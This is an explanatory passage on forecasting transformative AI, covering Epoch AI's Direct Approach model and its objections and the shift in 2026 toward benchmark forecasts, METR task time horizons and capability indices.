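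In May 2023, Epoch AI released an interactive version of its Direct Approach model that adds forecasts of algorithms, prices and investment. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the interactive version's default settings gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050. *Direct Approach interactive model* states that these results are not its authors' overall views.

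People who supplied the inputs did not necessarily believe the output either. One tournament included superforecasters, people chosen for their records of accurate prediction. With their forecasts as inputs, the model gave a 53% chance by 2070, but superforecasters there gave 3.75% when asked directly. With the subject experts' forecasts, the model gave 65%, compared with 16% when the experts were asked directly. The participants may have doubted the model's method, or they may not have thought through what their own inputs implied.

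### Objections to the Direct Approach

The method divides by the distance to the floor, so uncertainty about the floor makes the answer uncertain too. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on web text from 2026, an ideal judge would need about 140 bytes of text with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' working floor and 30 with their lowest plausible floor. With their highest plausible floor, no amount of text would be enough.

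The fitted loss floor may also be higher than the entropy of human writing. The judge could then use patterns that the model will never learn, and the calculation would overstate how long the model can pass as human.

Another difficulty is that loss measures how well a model predicts human text, while a real judge would often read text the model wrote. Liu treats the two cases as equivalent when the model is close enough to human. But Cao and colleagues found that models' writing drifts from human text as small errors accumulate, so a long passage may be easier to detect as machine-written than the model's loss suggests.

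Text is also an incomplete record of work. A scientific paper leaves out most of the failed experiments and discarded ideas behind it, and it is valuable partly because it differs from earlier papers. A model could learn to write convincing papers without being able to make discoveries. Conversely, an AI system might do useful research even if any reader could tell that a machine wrote its text.

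Barnett and Besiroglu thought the required length of text was perhaps their largest uncertainty. Their colleagues' guesses ranged from about 3,000 to 140,000 tokens, and they acknowledged that for many tasks there was little basis for an estimate except intuition. They also used a scaling law fitted to a general mixture of text, although loss on scientific papers may have a different floor and improve at a different rate. They suggested testing the method on games such as chess and Go, where researchers already know how much compute mastery took.

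### What forecasters use in 2026

Most forecasts in 2026 instead rely on what models can do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions with results on several benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were less accurate on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

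Task time horizons have become especially influential. The research organization METR measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that these horizons would double every 170 days. At that rate, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years.

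METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated that the length of tasks models complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If the 80% horizon grew equally fast, Redwood's four years would shrink to about two. A time horizon is easier to relate to work than a loss is, but measuring it requires enough long tasks. By May 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

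Other forecasters use indices that combine many benchmarks into one score. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* discusses the pace of progress in 2026 "as measured in effective compute or something like ECI", the Epoch Capabilities Index. Loss still matters indirectly, because researchers have often estimated effective compute from the loss that different training methods reach.

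Few developers of closed models publish losses that outsiders could use for a forecast. Liu noted in January 2024 that the companies behind the chat game's models had not released loss curves. OpenAI's graph for GPT-4 shows its loss on private code, so no one can place another company's model on it. Even a published loss could fail to reflect much of the recent progress. In 2025, Redwood Research thought that GPT-5's base model was probably not substantially better than those of its predecessors, and took this as a sign that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from further training on text.
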